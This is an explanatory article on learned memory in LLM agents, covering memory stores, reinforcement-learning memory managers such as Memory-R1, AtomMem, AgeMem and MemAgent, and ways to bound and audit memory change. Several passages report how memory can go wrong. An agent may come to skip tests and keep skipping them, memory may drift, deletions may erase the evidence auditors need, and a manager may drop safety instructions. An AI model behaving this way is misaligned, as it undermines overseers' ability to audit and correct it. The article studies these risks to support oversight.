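# Learned memory in LLM agents, and how to keep it bounded and auditable

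## What an agent's memory is, and what can be learned in it

An LLM agent is a large language model that works through a task in steps. It calls a tool (a web search, a shell command, an edit to a file), reads the result and chooses its next action, until it completes the task or ends the attempt. Its memory is whatever it carries over from earlier steps and tasks. Researchers and companies have worked on agent memory since 2023, largely because it offers a way to improve an agent after release without retraining the model.

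That model is usually frozen, meaning that its weights, the billions of numbers set by training, do not change while people use it. Apart from chance, its output depends only on those weights and the text it is given. When a session ends and the text is gone, the model retains nothing from it. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 435 works, describes the usual arrangement as a cycle in which the agent takes a task, acts and resets, losing its observations and the record of its mistakes.

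Many working agents still start each task with no memory of earlier ones. *Inside the Scaffold* (2026), which classifies coding agents by their source code, lists five that treat every task as independent, including SWE-agent and OpenHands. Some agents of this kind load instructions that a user has written, but the classification does not count those as memory because the agent never writes to them. Even Claude Code, a coding agent that does keep notes, opens each session with a fresh context, according to Anthropic's documentation. Du (2026), in *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents*, illustrates the problem with a debugging assistant that reads the same README every Monday and then retries the fix that crashed the build on Friday.

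### Three places to keep experience

The context window is the text that the model can read at one time. An agent can use anything in it immediately, so if it has just seen an error message, it can act on it in the next step. But the window is finite and lasts only as long as the session. When it fills up, the software around the model (the harness) replaces older text with a summary, a step called compaction. Du warns that repeated summaries lose rare details, and gives a hypothetical example in which an agent is told on the first day never to call the production database directly, and that instruction is gone by the third round of compaction.

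*One Run Is Not Enough* (2026) provides some evidence for this worry. In 16 runs of a coding agent built on Gemma 4, a small open model, compaction occurred in 13, and 53 of the 83 exact repeats of an earlier read, command or question came after a compaction. These counts don't establish that the agent repeated itself because it had forgotten. The study also tested a reminder, putting the last finding of the agent's exploration back into the context after each compaction, and found no measurable difference.

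An external store, or memory store, is text or data outside the model that later sessions can read, such as a folder of notes, a database or a search index. Its entries stay separate, so a person can read, correct or delete a single one, and the store can grow without changing the model. The contents still reach the model only through the context window, so something has to choose which entries to include. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026), a survey, uses the term "functional forgetting" to describe when an old entry falls so low in the search ranking that the agent never sees it again, even though it is still on disk.

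Finally, further training can write experience into the weights, or into a small add-on to them. The agent then doesn't have to search for a lesson, and the lesson may carry over to cases unlike the one it came from. Du asks where in the weights a user's birthday would be stored. Nobody can say, so inspecting or deleting it is hard. Every new fact also requires a round of training. Titans and Hope, two designs whose weights change during use, belong in this group. Some surveys treat the model's internal activations as a separate place for memory, which *Memory in the Age of AI Agents* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) calls latent memory. *Learning to Remember* (2026) groups activations with the weights, which makes sense for auditing because a person can read neither.

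### From a failed command to a stored note

Du writes the life of a memory as a cycle of writing, managing and reading, in two equations:

$$a_t = \pi_\theta(x_t,\; R(M_t, x_t),\; g_t)$$

$$M_{t+1} = U(M_t, x_t, a_t, o_t, r_t)$$

At step $t$ the agent receives an input $x_t$, and the retrieval function $R$ fetches what seems relevant to it from the memory $M_t$. The model $\pi_\theta$, with weights $\theta$, combines the input and the retrieved content with the agent's current goals $g_t$ and produces an action $a_t$. The environment returns an observation $o_t$ and sometimes a score $r_t$. The function $U$ then produces the next state of the memory by appending entries, merging duplicates, settling contradictions and deleting entries. Each of these changes is called a memory operation.

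This example of the cycle is invented, but it combines details from systems in use. A coding agent runs a project's API tests, which fail because nothing responds on a certain port. The agent opens the test configuration, sees that the tests need a local Redis server (a small database), starts one and reruns the tests, which pass. The raw record of the commands, outputs and outcome is called an episode.

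The next step is writing the memory, and *MemDev-Bench* (2026) describes how Mem0, an open-source memory system, does this for Claude Code. Small scripts collect the user's prompts, the agent's replies, the paths of changed files and shortened diagnostics from failed commands. A language model then selects what to keep, under instructions to exclude passing exploration and bare test results. It should therefore discard "The API tests failed on Monday" but keep "the API tests need a local Redis server". In the memory that GitHub (2026) built for its Copilot agents, a note has a subject, a fact, a reason and citations to particular lines of code. For the Redis note, the citation would point to the configuration line that specifies the Redis port.

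During the week, other sessions add notes. The system may merge two notes about Redis. It may also consolidate several episodes, rewriting them as a general rule such as "start the project's services before running any tests". The rule is short and covers more cases than the original note did, but it may be false for some of them.

The following Monday, a new session begins with an empty context and a task that involves the API. The harness places the note in the prompt. GitHub's design has the agent check the cited lines before it relies on a note. If the configuration still names Redis, the agent starts the server first, avoids last week's failure and stores the note again under a new date. If the project has dropped Redis, the agent should store a corrected version. In its public preview notice, GitHub (2026) gave the memories a lifetime of 28 days.

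The cycle would also have preserved a bad note. If the agent had wrongly concluded on the first Monday that the API tests were broken and should be skipped, it would have skipped them a week later too, and so never seen the evidence against its conclusion. Du calls this self-reinforcing error.

It is unsettled whether notes help overall. GitHub reports that, in a test of its own product, developers merged 90% of its coding agent's pull requests (proposed code changes) with memory and 83% without. In *Stratum*, Sehgal (2026) gave a fresh agent the notes from an earlier session on eight real bugs. It identified the file at the root of the problem in 21 of 24 trials, compared with 6 of 24 for an agent that had only search. The effect is large, but the experiment is small, and an agent that finds the right file may still fail to fix the bug. *VibeMemBench* (2026) changes only the memory, keeps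 the task, agent, tools and budget constant, and scores the results with executable tests. *One Run Is Not Enough* reports that 11 of the benchmark's 12 pairings of a model with a memory system failed to beat the baseline with memory switched off.

### Content, policy and weights

Papers can mean quite different things by "learned memory". In the Redis example, the agent learned by adding a note. Only the stored content changed, while the model and the rules for writing notes stayed the same.

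Those rules are the memory policy, which chooses the next memory operation. A developer can fix the policy in code (for example, keep the fifty most recent notes), prompt the model to use its own judgement, or train the policy. *A Survey of Agentic Reasoning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes Memory-R1 as using reinforcement learning to train a model to add, update and delete entries. The benefit of a note may appear a week after it is written, if at all, so the training procedure must trace that benefit back to the decision to write the note.

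*Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* describes two coupled loops, an inner one that changes the contents of the memory store and an outer one that changes the policy for managing it. It adds that in many systems, designers train the controller in advance and then freeze it. An agent with a learned memory policy may therefore continue to acquire new facts after release without getting better at choosing which to keep.

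When weights act as memory, the separation disappears. A model trained on Monday's episode might start Redis without leaving a note for anyone to read. An auditor can find a changed note by comparing two text files, but can detect a change of policy only from a pattern across many decisions. Undoing a change of weights requires a saved copy of the old weights.

### Taking in the new and keeping the old

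Continual learning means improving over a sequence of tasks without losing what was learned earlier. *A Survey of Self-Evolving Agents* (Gao, Geng et al., 2025) describes the aim as a balance between plasticity, the capacity to acquire new knowledge, and stability, the preservation of old knowledge. It cites work going back to McCloskey and Cohen (1989). The two conflict in a neural network because the same weights serve many tasks, so an adjustment that lowers the error on new data can raise it on old data. Researchers call severe cases of this catastrophic forgetting.

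An external store avoids that problem, since a note about Redis cannot damage the model's French, but the conflict reappears among the notes. *Controlled Memory Interference in Continual LLM Agents* (2026) defines plasticity and stability in a way that fits a store. An agent shows plasticity when it adopts a valid, lasting update over the state that the update replaces, and stability when it keeps an established state despite newer evidence that is temporary or applies only in one context. The agent should abandon its note about Redis if the project moves to another database for good, but keep it if a colleague substitutes something else while Redis is down for an afternoon. The two cases may look nearly identical in the log. A rule that the newest entry wins fails in the second case, and a rule that favours whatever has worked so far fails in the first. The paper does not assume that improving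 plasticity must reduce stability, or the reverse, and adding dates and conditions to notes could plausibly help with both.

Consolidation removes the details that would settle such a case. In *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (2026), agents working on a stream of abstract puzzles could retain, delete or consolidate their episodes. They mostly retained the episodes, and they outperformed agents that had to consolidate.

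### Bounded size and bounded change

A bounded memory has a memory budget $B$, a fixed limit in entries, tokens or bytes, so that $|M_t| \le B$ at every step. A budget limits cost, and it also guards against the errors that can spread from entry to entry and make agents worse when a store grows without restriction. *From Storage to Experience* (Luo, Tian and colleagues, 2026) cites two studies that support this second motive. A program can enforce the budget by counting, but the limit applies only to what it counts. For example, Claude Code loads at most 200 lines or 25KB of its index of notes when a session starts, which limits how much it reads but leaves the other note files free to grow.

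None of this limits how far the agent's behaviour may change. Replacing "run the tests before every commit" with "skip the tests before every commit" barely changes the length of the store but affects every later session. Adding a thousand entries that no search ever returns leaves behaviour unchanged. Limiting behavioural change requires a saved and tested reference version of the memory, $M_{\text{ref}}$, and a measure $D$ of the difference in behaviour. The current memory $M_t$ must then satisfy $D(M_t, M_{\text{ref}}) \le \varepsilon$, which has to be checked by running the agent on tasks.

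It is not enough to keep each update small. *SAGE* (2026), which presents a memory in the form of a graph, includes a theorem that the total change in its retrieval scores over many rounds is at most the sum of the changes in the single rounds. The same reasoning holds for any distance between behaviours. If each of $T$ updates moves the agent by at most $\delta$, then

$$D(M_T, M_0) \le \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} D(M_{t+1}, M_t) \le T\delta.$$

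If each memory update may change an agent's behavior on at most 1% of test tasks, a hundred updates can change its behavior on all of them without breaking that limit. This is the worst case, and in practice some changes will cancel out. But it shows why a check that compares each version of memory only with the previous one can miss memory drift, a gradual departure from what the evidence or the original instructions support. Comparing each version with a fixed reference version would catch the drift, at least on the test tasks.

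Some authors use "bounded" to mean that only certain parts of the agent may change. In *Recursive Experiential-Working Memory Evolution for Long-Horizon Agent Harnesses* (2026), the memory layer evolves while the model, the patching procedure and the validation check stay fixed. This usefully prevents the agent from rewriting the validation check, but its memory could still contain an instruction such as "skip the tests".

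### The update loop in a control engineer's terms

Control engineers call a system closed-loop if it measures its own results and open-loop if it does not. In an example from University of Illinois course slides, an open-loop controller computes a car's throttle in advance from the desired speed, so the car's speed is wrong on a hill. A closed-loop controller measures the actual speed and acts on the error, which is the desired speed minus the measured speed.

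For an agent's memory, the state is the content of the store. The proposed change is a candidate edit, such as the Redis note. Measurement means running the agent with the edited memory and comparing its results with those of the reference version and the no-memory baseline. Correction means accepting, rewording or refusing the edit, and sometimes returning the whole store to an earlier saved state (a rollback). *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) has a similar scheme, in which one mechanism proposes updates from the record of a task and another commits, revises, ignores or quarantines them. A gate is a check that an edit must pass before it takes effect. *A Kinetic Theory of the Gated Self-Evolving LLM Agent* (2026) takes the SkillOpt system as its model. SkillOpt limits the size of each edit to a document of skills, applies a strict gate and keeps a buffer of failed edits.

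An agent that saves every note it judges useful sees the result of each command it runs, but its memory is an open loop because nothing measures whether the notes improve later work. Ding and colleagues found a similar imbalance in the research, which pays more attention to accumulating and retrieving stored state than to governing or recovering it.

In a Pearson textbook's terms, a regulator holds its output steady against disturbances, and a tracking system follows a changing reference signal. An agent's memory faces a conflict between old and new because it has to do both jobs, holding old abilities steady while following a changing project.

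The analogy has limits, though. A pass rate on a few dozen tasks is slow, expensive and imprecise compared with a speedometer reading, and it covers only what those tasks test. Correction can also come late, because a bad note may go unread for weeks before it does any harm. Stability proofs in control theory also rest on equations. *A Control-Theoretic Foundation for Agentic Systems* (2026) includes an agent's memory in the state of a system and proves that the system settles down exponentially fast if its parts satisfy certain bounds. A folder of English sentences comes with no such bounds, so control theory's vocabulary helps in designing an update loop, but its guarantees don't carry over.

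### Early systems, and the questions they left

The basic designs date from 2023. Du reports that Reflexion had an agent write a short post-mortem after a failed attempt and read it before the next one, and that it solved 91% of the programming problems in HumanEval at the first try, against 80% for GPT-4 without reflection. Generative Agents simulated a town of 25 characters and kept a timestamped stream of observations for each. The model periodically drew more general reflections from these observations, and the system ranked memories by recency, relevance and importance. MemGPT adapted virtual memory from operating systems by having the model call functions to move text between its context window and two larger stores outside it. In all three, the designers wrote the memory policy as fixed rules or as a prompt.

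Later work addresses questions these systems left open. Can training teach a model to edit its own memory better than prompting does, and does the skill transfer to other tasks? What does an agent lose by repeatedly rewriting a fixed-length memory? If experience is stored in the weights, can anyone inspect or remove it? What happens to an agent that stores everything, and which entries should be deleted first when it reaches its memory limit? How can a tester tell whether an agent has learned something or just has a longer prompt? If every update must pass a check, be logged and be reversible, how much can the agent's behaviour still change?

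## Memory-R1: training a model to edit its own memory

Mem0 and similar systems prompt a model to maintain a memory store, but the model never learns whether its edits were good. In *Memory-R1*, Yan, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained a model to edit memory using reinforcement learning, in which a model tries actions, receives a score for the result and becomes more likely to repeat actions that scored well. They argue that labelling every edit as right or wrong by hand would be impractical. It is much easier to check whether the edited memory leads to a correct answer.

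Memory-R1 keeps a store of short sentences about the people in a long conversation. After each turn, a language model extracts facts worth keeping, and a search finds similar entries already in the store. A model called the memory manager then chooses an operation for each fact: ADD a new entry, UPDATE or DELETE an existing one, or leave the store unchanged (NOOP). When a question arrives, a search returns 60 entries, 30 for each speaker. A second model, the answer agent, picks out the relevant ones and uses them to answer.

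The right choice is usually to leave memory unchanged. *Fortunate Recall* (2026) rebuilt this design with GPT-4.1-mini and no reinforcement learning, and ran it on 1,400 sessions with 40 simulated users. Of 65,411 operations, 89.3% changed nothing, 7.8% added an entry, 1.7% updated one and 1.2% deleted one. That is still 809 deletions, or about 20 per user.

### A second dog

In one conversation that Yan and colleagues used, Andrew has adopted a dog named Buddy and later tells a friend that he has named another new dog Scout. An untrained manager wrongly deleted the entries about Buddy's adoption and Andrew's walks with Buddy, then added one about Scout. It had been prompted to delete any memory that a new fact contradicts, and it treated the second name as a contradiction. The trained manager made a single update to record both adoptions in one entry. Only the trained manager's store has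 the information needed to answer correctly how many dogs Andrew has adopted.

In another conversation, the store listed Joanna as allergic to most reptiles and to animals with fur. When she mentioned turtles and cockroaches, the untrained manager deleted that entry and added one that listed only those two allergies, so the fur allergy was lost. The trained manager kept the fur allergy, but its new entry lists cockroaches as reptiles. Yan and colleagues chose both cases as illustrations, so the cases show what kind of error occurs but not how often.

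### From an answer's score to an edit

During training, Memory-R1 removes the usual delay between an edit and the question that depends on it. Each training example combines a memory store built by GPT-4o-mini from the preceding turns (24 turns according to the paper's text, 50 according to its pseudocode), the current turn, and any questions linked to that turn. The manager proposes an edit, a program applies it, and the answer agent, frozen for this phase, answers from the changed store. The reward is 1 if the answer exactly matches the reference answer and 0 otherwise:

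$$R_{\text{answer}} = \text{EM}(y_{\text{pred}}, y_{\text{gold}})$$

The training algorithm needs only the score and the probability with which the manager chose the edit. It raises that probability if the score was better than expected, without having to trace an error back through the text of the store.

Yan and colleagues tried two algorithms for this. The older one, proximal policy optimization (PPO), trains a second network, the critic, to predict the expected score. The advantage $A$ is the amount by which the actual score beats the prediction. PPO then maximises

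$$\mathcal{J}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\min\left(\rho_\theta A,\; \text{clip}(\rho_\theta, 1-\epsilon, 1+\epsilon)\,A\right)\right],$$

where $\rho_\theta$ is the edit's probability under the new weights divided by its probability under the old ones. Suppose the manager chose a successful edit with probability 0.30 and $\epsilon$ is 0.2. The objective then gives no further credit for raising the probability above 0.36, which stops a few lucky scores from changing the model too much at once.

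Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) does without the critic. The manager produces several candidate edits for the same fact and the same store, and the algorithm compares their rewards with one another:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

Here is an invented example with four candidates for the fact about Scout. The question is how many dogs Andrew has adopted.

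| Candidate edit | Answer from the edited store | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| UPDATE the Buddy entry to include Scout | 2 dogs | 1 | +1 |
| ADD a separate entry for Scout | 2 dogs | 1 | +1 |
| NOOP | 1 dog | 0 | −1 |
| DELETE the Buddy entry | no dogs | 0 | −1 |

The mean and standard deviation of the rewards are both 0.5, so each advantage is 1 or −1. If the update alone had produced the right answer, the mean would be 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43. The update's advantage would then be 1.73 and the others' −0.58, so a rare success is reinforced more strongly. When all four candidates succeed or all four fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group. The separate entry for Scout gets the same reward as the neater update because the reward depends only on the answer.

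Memory-R1's version of GRPO also subtracts a penalty for moving too far from a reference copy of the model. When Yan and colleagues trained the answer agent with each algorithm, it improved faster at first with GRPO, but the final rewards were similar.

### Acting on part of the store

A longer task needs many edits, and the model makes each one without seeing the whole store. Huo, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *AtomMem*, describe this as a partially observable Markov decision process, the standard mathematical model of someone who acts in steps on incomplete information. The state has two parts, the outside environment and the memory:

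$$s_t = (s_t^{\text{env}}, s_t^{\text{mem}})$$

Each action also has two parts, such as a web search and a change to the store. The model observes only the current text and the entries it has retrieved. If the entry about Buddy is not retrieved when the text mentions Scout, the manager cannot detect that the entry needs updating.

Memory-R1 leaves retrieval to a fixed search, whereas AtomMem makes it one of the model's decisions. AtomMem's model can create, read, update and delete entries, and can do several of these in one step. After a read request, it sees up to six entries at the next step. The model also keeps a scratchpad, a running note that it sees at every step.

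*Agentic Memory* (Yu, Yao and colleagues, 2026) goes further with AgeMem, a system in which one model does the task, edits the store and manages its own context window. The model has six tools. ADD, UPDATE and DELETE change the store. RETRIEVE brings entries into the context, SUMMARY condenses the context, and FILTER removes irrelevant parts of it.

AgeMem trains the model in three stages. The model first sees useful information in casual conversation and may store some of it. The trainers then clear the context but keep the memory store, and give the model irrelevant messages that it should filter out or condense. Finally, the model receives a question and has to retrieve what it stored, because the original conversation is no longer in its context.

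The model sees the question only in the last stage, so it must decide what to store without knowing what it will need. Memory-R1's manager works under the same condition. AtomMem's model sees the question from the start and reads the documents with it in mind. This makes its problem easier and less like the one an agent faces when it writes notes for an unknown future task.

### One score for many edits

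AtomMem gives a whole run one reward, for the final result. It subtracts the average reward of the other attempts at the same task, without dividing by the standard deviation, and applies the difference equally to every token that the model produced. AgeMem standardises the final reward and copies the resulting advantage to all earlier steps:

$$A_t^{(k,q)} = A_T^{(k,q)}$$

Here $k$ numbers the attempts at task $q$, and $T$ is the last step. Yu and colleagues call the method step-wise GRPO, but every step in a run receives the same credit. If a run contains nine useful edits and one harmful deletion and still ends in a correct answer, training reinforces the deletion too. The algorithm can separate harmful deletions from useful edits only over many runs, as runs with harmful deletions fail more often. Huo and colleagues acknowledge that more precise methods should exist and leave them to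 future work.

AgeMem does add other rewards to the one for the final answer. A third of the weight goes to the task, a third to managing the context and a third to managing the store. The last third covers the quality of stored entries, the relevance of retrieved ones, and maintenance. Yu and colleagues write that the maintenance reward is for "meaningful" updates and deletions, but their formula rewards any update or deletion. With their weights, a pointless edit can add a ninth of a point to the total reward, compared with a third for a perfect answer.

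On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from several Wikipedia paragraphs, the extra rewards raised the score from 0.509 to 0.544 with Qwen2.5-7B, but only from 0.546 to 0.555 with Qwen3-4B.

Other researchers have tried to give each edit its own credit. *Fine-Mem* (2026) tests the model with questions about each chunk of text and divides the final reward among the steps. *MemReader* (2026) scores the content of an operation as well as the choice to perform it. *Memory-R2* (2026) argues that Memory-R1 does not handle credit across sessions once memory states diverge. GRPO's comparison is fair when all the candidates start from the same store. If one run has deleted Buddy and another has kept him, their later edits start from different stores, and those edits may not be the cause of a difference in score.

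### How much the training gained

The table gives the main results. Memory-R1's score is the percentage of answers that another language model judged correct. The other two scores are averages over several benchmarks, so scores can be compared only within a row.

| System and model | Training data | After reinforcement learning | Same design without it | Best other system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory-R1, LLaMA-3.1-8B | 152 questions from LoCoMo | 62.7 | 58.8 (imitation of GPT-5) | 45.7 (Mem0) |
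| AtomMem, Qwen3-8B | Three question-answering sets and a web-search set | 58.8 | 50.3 | 56.7 (MemAgent) |
| AgeMem, Qwen2.5-7B | HotpotQA | 42.0 | 33.4 | 37.1 (Mem0) |
| AgeMem, Qwen3-4B | HotpotQA | 54.3 | 45.6 | 45.7 (A-Mem) |

Memory-R1 beats Mem0 by a wide margin on LoCoMo, a benchmark of long conversations from which Yan and colleagues held back 1,307 questions for testing. Its lead over imitation is much smaller. When they trained the same architecture to copy memory operations and answers generated by GPT-5, it scored 58.8, ahead of the PPO version's 57.5. With Qwen2.5-7B, GRPO scored 61.5 and imitation 61.1. Matching the imitation-trained model without GPT-5 demonstrations is still useful, but most of the lead over Mem0 comes from training of some kind, and imitation can produce much of that lead.

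Part of the improvement also seems to come from the style of the answers. In a separate set of results for Qwen2.5-7B, GRPO raised the F1 score, which measures word overlap with the reference answer, from 29.4 to 41.3, but the judge's score fell slightly, from 58.4 to 57.5. A reward for exact matches favours short answers, which overlap better with short references. When Yan and colleagues used the judge's score as the reward for the answer agent, the judge's score rose and F1 fell, because the answers became longer. But the 3B and 14B versions of Qwen2.5 improved on both measures. The judge's score rose from 41.2 to 57.9 for the 3B model and from 50.8 to 63.5 for the 14B model.

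Good answers also depend on how the answer agent reads the store. Training that agent raised the judge's score from 47.8 to 62.7 with LLaMA-3.1-8B. Having it filter the retrieved entries before answering accounted for 2.6 points. But training the agent helped about three times as much when GPT-4o-mini managed the memory as when LLaMA-3.1-8B did, so the quality of the editing still mattered.

Huo and colleagues trained AtomMem on inputs of 200 documents, with up to ten questions at once, and tested it on up to 800 documents. They don't say how many training examples they used. On average, AtomMem scored only about two points higher than MemAgent, which rewrites a fixed-length memory as it reads, and MemAgent scored higher on WebWalkerQA, one of the two web benchmarks.

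Removing AtomMem's update operation lowered question-answering scores by 4.9 to 7.2 points. Removing deletion lowered them by at most 1.3 points, which Huo and colleagues attribute to documents that rarely conflict, so these tests provide little evidence of whether the model deletes well. They also retrained the model with a store limited to 20 entries and a prompt that encouraged deletion. The model then updated and deleted more, created less and almost stopped reading. They think this happened because the store lost so many useful entries early in training that the model learned not to read from it.

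The most informative comparison for AgeMem is with rivals given the same reinforcement learning and context-management tools. With these additions, A-Mem's average on three benchmarks rose from 35.6 to 41.7, closing about three quarters of its gap with AgeMem, which averaged 43.7. LangMem, another memory system, slightly overtook AgeMem on ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks. Yu and colleagues attribute AgeMem's remaining lead over A-Mem to having one policy control everything.

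### Recall is not yet learning across tasks

An agent that correctly counts Andrew's dogs has remembered a conversation, but that doesn't show that its last job will help it do the next one better.

Memory-R1's store lasts through all the sessions of one conversation, up to 35 in LoCoMo. AtomMem starts each independent task with an empty store, $s_0^{\text{mem}} = \varnothing$, and Huo and colleagues distinguish this from memory that accumulates experience across tasks. AgeMem keeps its store through the three training stages but empties it before every new attempt. In these experiments, only the skill at editing, held in the model's weights, passes from one task to another. An AtomMem agent might take excellent notes while fixing the Redis problem on Monday and start the following Monday without them.

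AgeMem does provide evidence that the skill transfers to other tasks. After training only on HotpotQA, the Qwen2.5-7B version scored 61.4 on BabyAI, a set of grid-world navigation tasks, compared with 46.3 for the same design without reinforcement learning. On ALFWorld, the scores were 41.1 with reinforcement learning and 37.9 without it. Yu and colleagues describe these as controlled settings and say the next step is persistent use with real people.

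*Toward Efficient Agents* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines an agent's memory with a distribution over its initial state, which allows memory to persist because that state could be the store left by the previous task. Training would then have to credit an edit for its effect on later tasks, which none of these three systems attempts. *MemRL* (2026) comes closer to testing such learning. It builds up a memory over many tasks, freezes it and tests it on tasks the agent has not seen. Its success rate there was 2.8% higher on average than that of MemP, the strongest competing method, so the contents of the memory helped on new tasks.

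### Objections from transfer to deletion

Yan and colleagues report that Memory-R1, trained only on LoCoMo, also improved on two other conversation benchmarks. On one of these, LongMemEval, training with GRPO raised the judge's score for both base models, but training with PPO lowered it for Qwen2.5-7B from 53.2 to 47.4.

*Hindsight Memory-PRM* (2026) found a larger problem with its own trained manager. Accuracy dropped from 77.5% to 58.4% when a policy trained on LoCoMo moved to LongMemEval, and a policy trained only on final outcomes scored 44.1%. LongMemEval includes questions about what the assistant said and about facts that later changed, and neither fitted the categories of information that the policy had learned to store. With new categories, the scores rose to 71.2% and 52.6% without retraining. This is compatible with Memory-R1's gains, since a transferred policy can beat an untrained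 one and still fall well short of one trained for that task. It also suggests that assigning credit to individual edits more accurately helps with transfer.

The choice of tools may matter too. *Coding Agent Memory Post-training* (2026) found that training a model to keep its memory in ordinary files worked better than training it to use dedicated memory tools, probably because the base model already preferred files. The paper leaves open whether the skill transfers beyond the training data.

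Another objection is that training takes a lot of compute. AtomMem took two to three days to train on eight GPUs. Memory-R1 trained on only 152 questions but still used four H100 GPUs, or eight for the largest model. A trained manager can make up for some of this by running faster: AtomMem needed 98 seconds per task, compared with 248 for Mem0 and 662 for A-Mem. MemCon avoids training the language model by putting a small learned controller around it.

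Auditors face another problem, because a log can show that the manager deleted an entry but not why. AgeMem's model writes out some reasoning before it acts, but its delete tool takes only an entry's identifier and a confirmation. In a demonstration by Yu and colleagues, a user changes a preferred study session from 60 minutes to 120, and the agent records the new value with a note of the old one. Later it deletes that entry and writes a new one with no trace of the change. This destroys evidence an auditor would need to reconstruct what the agent had in memory and when, though Yu and colleagues present it as good housekeeping. *Fortunate Recall* favours a memory policy that people can read, and suggests that its categories could also constrain a trained manager.

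The most serious worry is that a model could learn to delete a fact that keeps someone safe. Under these rewards, a fact's value depends mainly on the questions asked in training. If no question concerns Joanna's fur allergy, Memory-R1's manager loses no reward when that fact is lost, and AgeMem's maintenance reward would favor deleting it. The same applies to an instruction never to touch the production database. None of the three papers tests for this. *Critical-State RL* (2026) comes closest to addressing it, with a score of −1 that overrides all other rewards when the model destructively clears its memory. That penalty would not catch the deletion of one vital entry. To cover that case, someone would have to mark in advance the entries that the model may not delete.

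## MemAgent: a fixed-length memory rewritten as the agent reads

Memory-R1, AtomMem and AgeMem edit a store one entry at a time, and their basic designs don't limit how large it grows. *MemAgent* (Yu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) takes a simpler approach. Its model reads a long document in segments and keeps a single block of notes, at most 1,024 tokens long (roughly 750 English words). After each segment, it writes a new version of the whole block to replace the old one. At the end, the model answers a question from the notes alone.

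If $m(t)$ is the memory before segment $t$ and $x(t)$ is the text of that segment, the update is

$$m(t+1) = f(m(t),\, x(t)), \qquad |m(t)| \le 1024.$$

Here $f$ is the language model with a prompt that includes the question, so the model, like AtomMem's, can look for relevant information from the start. The memory has no entries to add or delete, so a note stays in it only if the model copies the note out again after every segment.

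### Why the cost grows in a straight line

Each call to the model fits into a context window of 8,192 tokens. The question gets 1,024 of these, the segment 5,000, the old memory 1,024 and the new memory 1,024, and the prompt takes up the rest. An input of $N$ tokens needs $\lceil N/5000 \rceil$ calls. Because the size of a call has a ceiling, so does its cost, $c$:

$$\text{total cost} \le c \cdot \lceil N/5000 \rceil$$

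Doubling the text therefore doubles the work, while the memory stays the same size. A model that reads everything at once compares each token with all the earlier ones, so doubling the text quadruples the comparisons. For a document of 3.5 million tokens, MemAgent makes 700 calls and about 1/260 as many comparisons as such a model. Li, Yeh and Li (2026), in *Multi-Head Recurrent Memory Agents*, timed the same procedure at 31.5 seconds for 112,000 tokens and 224.9 seconds for 896,000, or about seven times as long for eight times the text.

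### One score for every rewrite

For a typical training document, the model rewrites its memory about six times and then answers the question. Only the answer is scored, as 1 or 0. The training algorithm, a relative of GRPO, has the model attempt each question 16 times. Much as in AtomMem, every token in an attempt gets the same credit, which is the attempt's score minus the average score across the 16 attempts. If four attempts succeed, every token in those four, including the memory rewrites, gets +0.75, and every token in the other twelve gets −0.25.

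This has the same weakness as AgeMem's single score. As *InfoMem* (2026) points out, two attempts that both end in the right answer get the same score, even if one memory holds only the evidence and the other also holds a lot of irrelevant text. *When to Memorize and When to Stop* (Sheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that MemAgent's memory did fill up with irrelevant text and soon reached its limit. The paper's version, GRU-Mem, can leave the memory unchanged after a segment and can stop reading early. It gets an extra reward for correctly judging whether a segment contains evidence. Without that reward, the model went back to updating its memory after segments that contained no evidence. With a 7B model, GRU-Mem was barely more accurate than MemAgent on HotpotQA (76.4% against 76.1%), but it cut the average time from 463 seconds to 209. The extra reward requires labels for the segments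 that contain evidence, which are easy to get only when researchers assemble the documents themselves.

### Results up to 3.5 million tokens

Yu and colleagues first trained MemAgent on 32,768 HotpotQA questions, hiding the relevant paragraphs among about 200 Wikipedia articles. They then trained it on a smaller, harder set of documents of up to 60,000 tokens. They tested it on 128 questions with documents up to 58 times that length. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

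| System | 7K tokens | 112K | 896K | 3.5M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MemAgent, 14B | 80.5 | 81.3 | 75.8 | 71.1 |
| MemAgent, 7B | 81.3 | 79.7 | 74.2 | 71.9 |
| Qwen2.5-14B-1M, reading directly | 60.2 | 50.0 | 0.0 | not tested |
| QwenLong-L1-32B, reading directly | 72.7 | 31.3 | 11.7 | not tested |
| Qwen2.5-14B with a search for eight articles | 78.1 | 76.6 | 74.2 | 64.8 |

The models that read the documents directly are weak baselines at these lengths. QwenLong-L1 accepted only 120,000 tokens of input, so it never received most of the text in the longest documents. Qwen2.5-14B-1M accepted 990,000 tokens but answered no questions correctly at 896,000.

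Ordinary search is a much stronger baseline. At 896,000 tokens it answered only two fewer questions correctly than MemAgent-14B, and at 3.5 million it answered eight fewer. On LongBench-QA, which combines five sets of questions about shorter texts, Yu and colleagues report an average of 51.0 for MemAgent-14B and 39.4 for the best search setting. They seem to have divided the sum of the five search scores by six. Dividing by five gives 47.3, which cuts the lead from 11.6 points to 3.7. With the 7B model, the lead is still 11.5 points after the same correction.

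Training accounts for much of MemAgent's success on long documents. When Li and colleagues ran the procedure on Qwen2.5-14B without reinforcement learning but with a larger memory of 4,096 tokens, accuracy fell from 62.2% on 7,000-token documents to 21.6% on 896,000-token documents.

### A fact dropped at segment 2

Suppose an agent reads a company's internal documents in ten segments to find out which team owns the checkout page's payment service.

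| Segment | Relevant text | Memory afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Checkout uses a separate payment service | Payment service: name unknown |
| 2 | A list of 300 services and their owners, including "Heron: Oslo team" | Payment service: name unknown |
| 3–8 | None | Payment service: name unknown |
| 9 | Checkout's payment service is Heron | Payment service: Heron, owner unknown |
| 10 | None | Payment service: Heron, owner unknown |

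At about 15 tokens a line, the memory has room for fewer than 70 of the 300 owners. At segment 2, nothing distinguishes Heron from the others, so the agent can reasonably drop its line, but it can't undo that decision later.

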